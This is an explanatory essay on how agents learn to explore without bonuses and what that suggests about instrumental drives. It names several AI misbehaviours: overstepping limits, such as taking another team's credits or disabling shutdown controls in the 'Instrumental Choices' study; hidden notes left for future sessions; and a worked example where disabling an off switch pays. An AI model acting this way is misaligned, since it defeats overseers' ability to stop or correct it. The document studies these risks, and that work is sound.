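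However, the reward doesn't filter out all useless information. If each kitchen had its own wallpaper, looking at the wallpaper would earn reward because it helps identify the kitchen. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier prediction-based methods for this reason, and DREAM's penalty on the code is meant to prevent it. When they removed the penalty in a navigation task, the agent spent its exploration on buses that never helped it reach a goal.

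Zhang and colleagues tested MetaCURE on six sets of simulated movement tasks and two sets of robot-arm tasks, most of which gave reward only at or near success. MetaCURE clearly outperformed RL², E-RL² and VariBAD. RL² did well on the simplest set, in which a point moves towards a hidden goal, but failed on more complex ones. Removing the intrinsic reward from MetaCURE sharply reduced its performance.

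That result doesn't show that task reward is insufficient in general. MetaCURE's explorer normally receives the intrinsic reward plus a share of the task reward it earns itself. Judging by that formula, an explorer without the intrinsic reward gets no credit for what the exploiting policy earns later, and that credit is what makes information worth gathering. The comparison with E-RL² is more relevant, because E-RL² does give early episodes credit for later reward and still did poorly.

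### Directed exploration towards a single goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the desired result, such as a peg inside a hole, and had it attempt that goal in every episode. The agent explored in a directed way even though it received no rewards, exploration bonuses, demonstrations or easier goals.

The algorithm learns one list of numbers to represent the agent's current situation and action, and another to represent a later situation. Training makes the two lists similar when the later situation followed the current one, and dissimilar otherwise. The agent then chooses actions for which the first list is close to the list representing the goal. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach initially expected this to work poorly, because the similarity between the lists means little for a goal the agent has never reached.

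Random actions never solved any of the four tasks, even in 600,000 episodes on each robot task and 400,000 on a spiral maze. The trained agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, 15,895 at inserting a peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before its first success on the robot tasks, it learned to move its arm, then push the object and finally pick it up. The number of new positions it visited levelled off once it succeeded regularly. A standard algorithm with a detailed, hand-designed reward rarely reached the goal.

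Bastankhah and colleagues later explained much of this. At first, the agent represents most places as similar to the goal. As it visits places without finding the goal, training makes them less similar to it, so the agent moves on. Once it finds the goal, places along the successful route become more similar to it. The effect resembles a novelty bonus that shrinks with each visit, but nobody designed it or chose its size. The researchers reproduced the effect in a version without neural networks, which suggests that it comes from the training objective rather than the type of network.

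All of this exploration happens during training, and the algorithm also includes an entropy term whose weight adjusts automatically. The exploration also depends on a suitable goal. When Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it got stuck and explored little. Researchers are still looking for more general methods. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for example, is about learning complex exploratory behaviour without external reward.

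### What took the place of a bonus during training

Most of the experiments that managed without a bonus for novelty or information used something else to help the agent find useful behaviour.

| Study | What helped during training | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, bandits | Entropy term, reduced from 1.0 to 0 | Varied actions early in training |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Recorded data from random actions | Examples of exploratory choices and their results |
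| Stooke and colleagues | Self reward-play, task selection and distillation | Practice at changing things, and a trained teacher |
| Bauer and colleagues | Task selection and distillation | Tasks of suitable difficulty, and a trained teacher |
| Baker and colleagues | Competition between teams | New problems whenever opponents improved |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pretraining on human text | Existing knowledge and habits |
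| Tajwar and colleagues | Pretraining on human text, and varied sampling | Existing habits, and several attempts to learn from |
| Norman and Clune | Separate explore policy, and extra weight on unlikely actions | Exploration that early losses don't discourage |
| Liu, Tang and Eysenbach | Learned representations and an entropy term | Movement towards unexplored places |

These aids help with different parts of the coupling problem. An entropy term or random data makes the chef more likely to find the ingredients but doesn't help it learn to cook. A teacher or pretraining can also provide some of the cooking skill, so exploring leads to higher reward sooner. Duan and colleagues' RL², which did worse than the Gittins approximation on long bandits, had neither kind of help.

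### Could broader training make bonuses unnecessary?

Liu et al. and Zhang et al. conclude that complex exploration needs its own objective, so both reward agents for gaining information. Schmied et al. (2025) give this view some support, since their small language model tried more arms with a bonus than with task reward alone.

Norman and Clune are more optimistic about doing without a designed bonus. They agree that exploring and exploiting need separate training, but expect that a suitable curriculum and enough computation could lead First-Explore to develop its own motivations, including something like curiosity. The agent would learn to exploit what random exploration finds, then learn to explore a little better, and repeat these steps on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

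In the maze, a curriculum might help even an agent trained end to end. If each place were good with probability 0.6 at first, visiting an unknown one would earn 0.2 on average, so the agent would have an immediate reason to visit places and could practise returning to the good ones. The designers could lower the probability to 0.3 once the agent returned reliably. This is only a calculation, and an agent might still stop exploring when the probability fell.

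Longer training on the same tasks is less promising. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay still in the treasure rooms almost immediately, and they failed because of the behavior the reward reinforced, not because they had too little practice. A broader range of tasks could change what they learn. AdA is the best evidence that breadth helps, though Norman and Clune suspect that AdA's tasks didn't require giving up early reward.

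The failures also come from fairly small experiments. Norman and Clune trained each agent on a single graphics processor for at most 75 hours. A large pretrained model may already be able to use what it finds, so exploring could raise its reward from the start. That isn't guaranteed, since Schmied and colleagues' largest model often calculated which arm to pull and then pulled another. Training a large model on the ten-armed bandit with task reward alone would test this directly, if it were done once with the fixed arm giving a reward of 0 and once with it giving 0.5. If the model explored equally well in both versions, scale and pretraining would have overcome a failure that a novelty bonus didn't fix in the treasure rooms.

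## Do such agents come to value information for its own sake?

Training an agent to explore for task reward could make it tend to seek information even when doing so brings no reward. Nobody would notice this in tasks like those it trained on, where seeking information usually leads to reward.

### Behaviour, drive and value

Suppose a robot chef opens every cabinet in an unfamiliar kitchen before it cooks. It may have estimated that a better pan would be worth the delay. It may instead have a drive, an internal process that pushes it to open closed doors without estimating what that is worth. Or it may value discovery as an end, in which case it would let the dinner burn to see inside one more cabinet, even if it estimated that nothing in there could improve the meal.

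An observer sees the same behaviour in each case. A person can also have a drive to do something she doesn't value. For example, someone who can't stop checking her phone may think the checking is worthless and pay for an app that blocks it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, rely on this distinction in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would have to investigate the world but wouldn't have to be curious, because it could estimate what a piece of information is likely to be worth and seek it on that basis. They are responding to people who hope that the need to investigate would make a superintelligence curious, so that it would share at least one human value. Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope rests on a false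 choice between taking joy in discovery and having no interest in learning anything.

One difficulty is information whose use nobody can foresee. A curious person might dig at a discoloured patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn from such cases too. It could notice that apparently pointless investigations sometimes turn out to be useful, work out which kinds do so most often, and set aside some time for them. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when doing so took little effort.

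Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that such an AI would give itself a feeling of curiosity if it had none. People open car doors to get into the car, and hardly anyone would take a pill to make opening them delightful. An AI that already investigates whenever it is worthwhile would have as little reason to make itself enjoy investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might even remove a curiosity drive it already had, since such a drive can waste effort on things like useless puzzles.

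Much of this argument concerns what a superintelligence would choose if it could inspect and rewrite its own goals. The agents in the experiments so far have no such choice, because training determines what they are like. In a footnote, If Anyone Builds It concedes that an AI that earned reward early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect these to look different from human curiosity. They also allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as people did.

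The first XLand project comes closest to the case in the footnote, since its first two generations of agents were rewarded for changing things. An agent trained on task reward alone is never rewarded for exploration itself, but if exploration comes shortly before reward in almost every task block, something similar might happen.

### Why a limited learner might need a drive

One objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a mind has to become capable before it can calculate what information is worth. A superintelligence could work out what to investigate, but a beginner doesn't know enough to make the estimates. A curiosity drive rewards the beginner for improving its picture of the world long before the improvement is useful. If minds usually become capable this way, many may still have the drive afterwards.

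Studies of animals offer some support. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) discusses two observations by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that are hard to explain if animals act only to satisfy bodily needs. Animals explore too early in life to have learned that exploring leads to food, and they sometimes explore when it is dangerous or when they are hungry. In a 1925 experiment, rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to cages with fresh bedding and explored it before eating, although food was in plain view.

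Exploring can be useful much later. Nagel describes a 1988 study in which a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena. Rats raised with toys and tunnels escaped through a cardboard ramp within three minutes, but rats raised in plain cages didn't. The first group presumably hadn't played in order to prepare for the car.

None of this shows that a rat values knowledge as an end, because it may just have a drive to explore that brings reward on average. A better test is whether animals seek information they can never use. Nagel reports that rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to find out early how a gamble had turned out, though knowing didn't help them. They gave up the most when the odds were close to even, and the result was therefore most informative. People behave similarly. In another experiment, participants waiting in a room could click trick pens, some of which gave a mild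 electric shock. They clicked an average of 4.2 pens whose labels left the result uncertain, compared with 1.7 they knew were harmless and 1.0 they knew would shock them.

Evolution gave these animals and people their curiosity, which shows that a process selecting for something other than curiosity can produce it, but not that every such process will. Nagel herself notes that reinforcement-learning agents with no curiosity can pick up knowledge while pursuing other rewards, and that in some environments they do as well as any agent could.

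### When the best reward is not the designer's goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a more precise version of the evolutionary argument. They distinguish fitness, which is what an outside judge such as evolution or a designer cares about, from the reward that an agent learns from during its life. The best reward is then the one that produces the fittest agents:

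best reward = the r that maximizes E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

Here F is the fitness of a whole lifetime, and the average is over the environments the agent might be born into. Under this definition, r need not resemble F.

In one experiment, each simulated animal lived on a small grid with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it on the step after opening the box. Fitness depended only on how many meals the animal ate. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not raise its fitness during that time.

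The researchers searched through 54,000 possible rewards. The best one gave −0.05 at most steps when the animal was hungry, but −0.01 when a box had just been opened, so opening a box was worth 0.04 more than doing nothing, even when the box was empty. Animals with this reward learned to open boxes during the foodless half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes once food appeared.

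Singh and colleagues compare this behavior to play and curiosity. It is closer to a preference for opening boxes, since the reward does not shrink as the boxes become familiar. Still, it shows how something useful only as a means can become rewarding in itself, because agents that find it rewarding do better.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a separate internal reward helps when an agent is limited in some way. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and could not remember where it had looked since its last meal.

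The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. They let the search combine a reward for eating with a reward for doing something it hadn't done lately:

internal reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

These are the best weights the search found. Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earns about 0.49, and after 100 steps about 0.98. A meal adds just 0.147, although the designers cared only about meals.

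| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. It probably kept returning to where it had last found food, the one place where the next worm never appeared. The other bird kept moving between corridors because it strongly preferred actions it had neglected.

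In the last row of the table, an agent that remembered where it had looked, and used that memory to plan, did best of all without any reward for neglected actions. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The internal reward helped most when the bird could plan a moderate number of steps. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach any worm, no internal reward could improve on the reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a separate internal reward helps less as agents become less limited.

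These results therefore support both the objection that drives help limited learners and Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a sufficiently capable mind can do without them. An agent trained by meta-RL falls somewhere between the two. Like the agent in the last row, it can keep track of what it has found, but its memory is imperfect.

These simulations also differ from agents like RL² in that each agent has a built-in place for an internal reward. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues searched for the best reward to put there. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* keeps the built-in place but replaces the search with learning, adjusting the internal reward to increase the task reward an agent collects over its whole lifetime. A recurrent network trained on task reward has no part reserved for an internal reward, so anything that works like one would have to form in its ordinary weights.

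### How a means could turn into an end

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this might happen. A trained network may itself search for actions that do well by some internal standard. Training favours any standard that leads to high reward on the training tasks, even if it differs from the reward itself. If two standards lead to the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour the right one.

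*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, if information was always worth having during training, an agent could continue to collect it when it no longer is.

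The eleven-arm bandit shows how little training does to prevent agents from valuing information for its own sake. Wang and colleagues' agent could have learned to compare the value of the eleventh arm's information with the reward lost by pulling it, or simply to pull that arm first. Both policies earn exactly the same reward on every training block, and the second probably takes less of the network's capacity.

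More varied training would separate them, though perhaps only weakly. Suppose one block in ten allowed a single pull. An agent that always asked first would lose 0.85 in each of those blocks, an average of 0.085 across all blocks. The best possible agent averages about 18.6 per block, so the habit would reduce reward by less than half of one percent. Training might still correct the habit eventually, but if such blocks were very rare, chance variation in reward could hide the loss.

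*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) provides some evidence about capacity. Binz and Schulz trained RL² agents while limiting how much information the network's weights could hold, then tested them on tasks including the horizon task, which psychologists use to study exploration in people. In this task, a player chooses between two arms with unknown average payoffs. The experimenter dictates the first four pulls, and in some games assigns three to one arm and one to the other. The player then gets either one free pull or six. Pulling the less familiar arm first gives information that can improve later choices if there are six free pulls, but not if there is only one.

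The agents chose the less familiar arm more often when they had six pulls left than in shorter games. This difference was larger in agents whose weights could hold more information. Agents with less capacity therefore adjusted their exploration less to whether they could use the results, as one would expect if a simple rule needs less capacity than a calculation. However, they may have explored too little in the long games rather than too much in the short ones, and only exploring too much in the short games would suggest that they valued information they could not use.

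An agent can also have a habit of pursuing something without valuing it. Langosco and colleagues' agent may have had something like a goal of owning keys, or only a tendency to move towards any key in sight. The same doubt applies to an agent that keeps asking questions whose answers it can't use.

### Offering information that cannot be used

The natural test is to offer a trained agent information that is certain to be useless and that it must give up reward to get. The one-pull version of the eleven-arm bandit does this, since asking lowers expected reward by 0.85 and the agent can't use the answer.

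Asking in a one-pull block would not show that the agent values information for its own sake, though. The block begins exactly like a five-pull block, so if Wang and colleagues' agent has only ever had five pulls, it may ask because it expects to use the answer on four more.

Near the end of a block, some of Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents switched to a small, nearby reward when too little time remained to reach the larger one. These agents still did worse on blocks of unfamiliar length, so an agent can learn to use its remaining time well but misjudge how much it has.

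Experimenters could check this by varying the length of the blocks in training and showing the agent how many pulls remain. They would have to leave out one-pull blocks with an informative arm, since otherwise training would teach the agent the answer to the test. To check that the agent had learned what a short block means, they could include an investment arm, which gives little reward now but raises the reward from every later pull. If the agent ignores the investment arm on its last pull but still gives up reward for useless information, it has probably noticed that no pulls remain after this one.

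The agent's own predictions would also help. Wang and colleagues used a training method in which the network chooses actions and also estimates its future reward. After the agent asks on the first of five pulls, its estimate should be about 14.8, which is the value of four pulls worth 5 each with their discount factor of 0.8. After it asks on its only pull, the estimate should be zero. If the estimate is still near 14.8 in that case, the agent is acting as though it had four more pulls.

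Another approach makes the information useless without changing the number of pulls. The experimenters could vary the target's payoff in training and show it to the agent at the start of each block. In the test, the target would yield 1, the same as the other nine candidates, so finding it would be pointless however many pulls remained, and asking would lower the agent's reward by 0.45. The experimenters could also reveal the target's position before the agent's only free pull. The informative arm would then tell the agent nothing new, so still choosing it would be a sign of habit.

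The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that an agent that values information values it enough to pay these prices.

| What leads the agent to ask | One pull left, target unknown | Five pulls left, target pays the same as the others | One pull left, target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with the right number of pulls | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| Calculation that expects more pulls | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
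| Habit of pulling that arm at the first chance | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Valuing information as an end | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask |

These tests would not distinguish an agent that valued information from one that had learned to ask whenever the target was unknown. Telling them apart would require a further change, such as moving the information to another arm, with a cue that the agent had learned to read, or offering the agent a fact about something other than the target. An agent with a habit tied to the target would ignore the new fact, whereas one that valued information in general might give up some reward to learn it.

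Experimenters could also vary how much the agent learns, as in the experiments with monkeys. If the agent has narrowed the target down to two arms, the answer gives it one bit of information instead of 3.32. But the expected reward lost by asking also rises, from 0.85 to 2.45, because a guess is now right half the time. For a fair comparison, the experimenters would have to add a fixed reward to the informative arm so that the loss was the same in both cases. They should also test smaller losses, because an agent that valued information at less than about 0.30 per bit would not ask at the ordinary one.

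If an agent gave up more reward for larger amounts of useless information, even of unfamiliar kinds, it would have at least a drive to acquire information. It would be harder to establish that it valued discovery as an end. One sign would be planning. If the agent took several unrewarded steps, in an order it had never practised, to learn a fact it estimated to be useless, it would be treating the fact as a goal. Some researchers might still call this a strong drive, and it isn't clear that behaviour alone could show which description is right.

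### What experimenters have tried so far

No published study appears to have run these tests on an agent that learned to explore from task reward alone. Binz and Schulz come closest, because information is useless in their one-pull games. But their agents trained on those games and knew how many pulls they had. The results therefore show that a network can learn to explore less when exploring is useless, but don't show what it would do without that training.

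*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports a similar test on people. Subjects could pay for information that would normally help them choose between schools. When they had no chance of getting into one of the schools, the information could make no difference, but about 17% were still willing to pay something for it. Subjects generally seemed to understand that information was worth more when they had higher priority for a place, which makes confusion a less likely explanation. A test on trained agents would need a comparable check.

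*CogBench* (2024) tests language models on the horizon task and treats the games with one free choice as a baseline for pure exploitation. A model that favoured the less familiar arm in those games would be choosing information it couldn't use. It might have learned that preference from human writing, however, so the result would be weak evidence about the effect of task reward unless researchers compared the model before and after training.

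Other work on language models measures curiosity by whether the models ask questions. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) counts a model as curious if its reply to a statement, such as one about football rituals in Brazil, contains at least one question that genuinely seeks information. The model gives up nothing by asking, and people ask such questions to be polite as well as to learn the answer.

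## What does learned exploration show about drives nobody built in?

Information, money, tools and time are useful for many different goals, so some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek them whatever goals their designers give them. Agents that learn to explore from task reward alone look like an early example of this, though they support some versions of the prediction much better than others.

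### Different goals, same first step

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defines as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The first he describes is the tendency of goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and improve themselves.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of his examples. An agent with a goal to achieve next year has a reason to keep running until then, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

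The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose ten robot chefs each have to make a different dish, and each needs one ingredient that is equally likely to be in any of ten closed cabinets. Opening a cabinet takes a minute, and a chef that searches at random opens 5.5 cabinets on average. A chef that first reads a list of the contents opens only one. If reading the list takes less than four and a half minutes, it saves each chef time on average, whatever the dish. A chef whose ingredient is already on the counter would save no time by reading it.

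Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Whether an agent could also come to value information for its own sake is a separate question.

Bostrom also describes limits on the value of knowledge. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, he restates the rule that information is worthless if it can't affect a decision, but adds that the standard calculation assumes that knowledge is only a means and that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. Both assumptions often fail in practice. Another note gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

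An agent with a modest goal may keep looking for information after reaching it. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. The agents in earlier sections stopped exploring because exploring reduced their reward, but checking doesn't reduce this agent's reward.

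### Leaving out the bonus doesn't prevent exploration

The claim that drives arise whether or not designers build them in can mean several things. The most modest version is that an agent can seek information even without an exploration bonus. One clear case is enough to establish this, and Wang and colleagues provide one. Their agent received no bonus, yet it gave up 0.85 in expected reward to find out where the target was.

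The entropy term in that agent's training doesn't weaken the case, because the claim is only about bonuses for exploring. A designer who finds no curiosity term in the reward function still knows little about whether the trained agent will probe its surroundings.

### Would every capable agent seek information?

There are many counterexamples to the claim that every capable agent will seek information. An agent with only one pull left in a bandit task does best not to explore. Lange and Sprekeler's agents learned not to explore when their blocks were short or their tasks too similar, and this wasn't a failure on their part.

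Bostrom makes the weaker claim that many agents are likely to pursue such goals. Testing it would require a sample of tasks chosen without regard to whether exploration increases reward, and the experiments described so far don't provide one. This is the main objection to treating them as evidence about drives. Wang and colleagues designed the eleventh arm to reveal the target's position. If it had given an average reward of 0.55 without revealing anything, the same training would have favoured an agent that never pulled it. One could therefore say that the designers did build the drive in, because they left exploration out of the reward but put the incentive for it into the environment.

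Most useful work involves gathering information before acting. A doctor orders a test before prescribing a drug, a mechanic listens to the engine before replacing a part, and a programmer reproduces a bug before trying to fix it. Anyone who trains an agent to do these jobs well, and rewards it only for the result, also rewards it for finding things out, even if they never think about exploration.

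I find no fault with this reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't go very far.

It explains why an agent would gather information when its task rewards doing so, but gives no reason to expect more than that. Some training tasks also lack the structure. A mathematics problem, for example, usually contains everything the solver needs.

Researchers could test how general the incentive to investigate is by collecting tasks from ordinary work, such as a company's repair requests, and comparing the best results an agent can get with and without investigating first. They could also train many agents on different goals in the same environment and count how many learn to consult the same source of information. AdA's training comes closest because its goals varied widely, but its designers deliberately hid the rules.

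### What is proved about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. They study finite Markov decision processes, in which the agent always knows what state it is in, and define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E over reward functions R [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the values comparable as the discount factor γ changes. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many reward functions.

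Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on and eventually settle in any of three others. Each of the four states has a different reward. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future should end up in the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways to assign the four rewards to the four states, the "off" state gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so staying on is optimal in the other three quarters.

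Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. By "most", they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, so the number of states it could reach later makes no difference.

The proof doesn't apply directly to trained agents because it concerns optimal policies, which training often fails to find. Norman and Clune's RL² agents, for instance, learned to spin on the spot in a maze where exploring would have earned more. The proof also relies on shuffling rewards, which treats a reward for being switched off as no less likely than any other, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points but expect their main conclusions to generalize.

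Turner and colleagues' results also don't cover exploration, because they assume an agent that always knows its state and how the environment works, and such an agent has nothing to find out. The paper leaves partly hidden environments to future work. Adding the agent's beliefs to the state, as the Bayes-adaptive equation does, wouldn't easily fix this, because some of the shuffled reward functions would then reward the agent for holding a particular belief, which is no longer task reward.

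An optimal agent doesn't always seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which the action leading to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, suppose a traveller could reach any of three towns from a road junction, but a different road leads more directly to two of them. Although the junction offers more choice, the traveller should take the other road unless the third town is the best destination.

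### Do survival and resources work the same way?

The most far-reaching claim is that self-preservation and resource acquisition will arise as exploration did. The incentives can look alike. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it works, and after each step there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off permanently. It can disable the switch by giving up one step of work. With five steps left, disabling the switch earns 4, while leaving it alone earns slightly more, about 4.10 on average. With six steps left, disabling it earns 5, while leaving it alone earns about 4.69 on average. The agent isn't rewarded for survival, but it earns more by disabling the switch once enough steps remain.

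An agent can learn from experience to avoid shutdown only if it sometimes faces a shutdown it can prevent during training. The exploring agents practised on thousands of task blocks in which information was available and useful. An agent whose episodes always run to the end gets no such practice at avoiding shutdown, though one that can plan might still work out what an off switch does.

A direct test would resemble the eleven-arm bandit. Researchers would train an agent from random weights on task reward alone and offer it an action that sacrificed immediate reward and whose only benefit was to keep the agent running or give it resources for later. They would then make the action useless and check whether the agent stopped taking it. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment is a simple precedent for the resource version, because the hiders learned to lock boxes and ramps away from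 the seekers without any reward for controlling objects.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. At each point, the model answered the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether each reply expressed instrumental reasoning of this kind.

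The share of such replies was 25.0% after training on worked examples and 38.2% after training on preferred answers. During reinforcement learning it peaked at 46.1%, then fell to 11.8% by the end, so training on task reward didn't steadily increase these replies.

This is weak evidence about what the model would do, because the prompts asked only for text and gave it no actions to take. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which could affect the comparison if the model's reasoning grew longer during training. Checkable mathematics problems give a model little chance to benefit from survival or resources, so the thesis doesn't clearly predict an increase.

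### When agents take forbidden shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the actions of ten language models, rather than their written answers, on seven office-style tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, cloud services were about to slow down because a team was short of credits. The agent could scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts included disabling the controls that would shut down a machine and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

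The prompt stated the task but didn't mention the shortcut. The agent could discover it from the system's documents, logs and tools, so the designers deliberately put the incentive in the environment. A program then checked what the agent had done to the system, without relying on the agent's account.

Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table shows how changes to the tasks affected the rate, with percentages calculated from the reported counts and differences.

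| Change to the task | Rate without the change | Rate with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Rules are vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompt calls success critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Critical prompt adds existential stakes | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Permitted shortcut is no longer useful | 8.1% | 0.5% |

The last row is the most informative about motives. The rules permitted the shortcut in both versions, but agents almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped. We would expect this if they used the shortcut as a means to an end, and it is evidence against a general urge to acquire credits or keep machines running. Urgent language in the prompt had almost no effect.

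Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used language models to help review the records of the 86 cases. They judged 83 to be genuine shortcuts, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. An agent that simply tries whatever might finish the job would produce much the same results.

The study doesn't show where the tendency came from. These models had learned from human text and gone through several kinds of training, so task reward is only one possible source. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR judged that AI agents involved in a real hacking incident seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their work was scored. Knowing how the scorer works could help with almost any scored task, but METR's judgement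 doesn't show which part of training caused the behaviour either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

### What designers can change

If exploration depends on what the environment rewards, designers can reduce it by changing the conditions under which it leads to more reward. Each change also makes the agent worse at something. Most of these drawbacks follow from how learned exploration works, but researchers have not yet measured them in capable agents.

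One option is to shorten the horizon, by ending task blocks sooner or giving later rewards less weight. In the eleven-arm bandit, a low enough discount factor would make the agent search at random instead of asking, and it would earn only about half as much over five pulls. A short horizon also removes the incentive to disable the switch in the earlier example, but it makes the agent poorly suited to long projects.

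Designers can also clear the agent's memory between attempts. The agent then has no reason to use one attempt to prepare for the next, but it also repeats its mistakes, and users have to explain everything again. If the agent can write files, clearing its memory may make hidden notes more useful to it. Leaving such notes was one of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

Narrowing the range of training tasks leaves the agent with less to find out, but it may then fail to investigate when something unfamiliar happens. A less drastic option is to keep the range broad and add tasks in which probing is useless or harmful, so the agent learns when not to probe. Designers then have to anticipate unwanted kinds of probing and make the added tasks common enough to affect training.

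Finally, designers can penalize probing. In the eleven-arm bandit, a penalty large enough to stop the agent from probing would also roughly halve its reward. In practice, it would make more sense to penalize harmless tests lightly and actions that affect other people's systems heavily. This works only if the training program can detect those actions and distinguish them from harmless tests.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested some simpler controls on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts and again blocking the official procedure. Without these controls, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a specific rule in the prompt. Most of the other runs under these two controls ended with the task unfinished.

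A third control gave the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck, and counted the report as an acceptable result. Shortcuts again fell to 4 of 18 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. The samples are small, and the task was still not done in those 14 runs, but a person would at least know that it needed attention.
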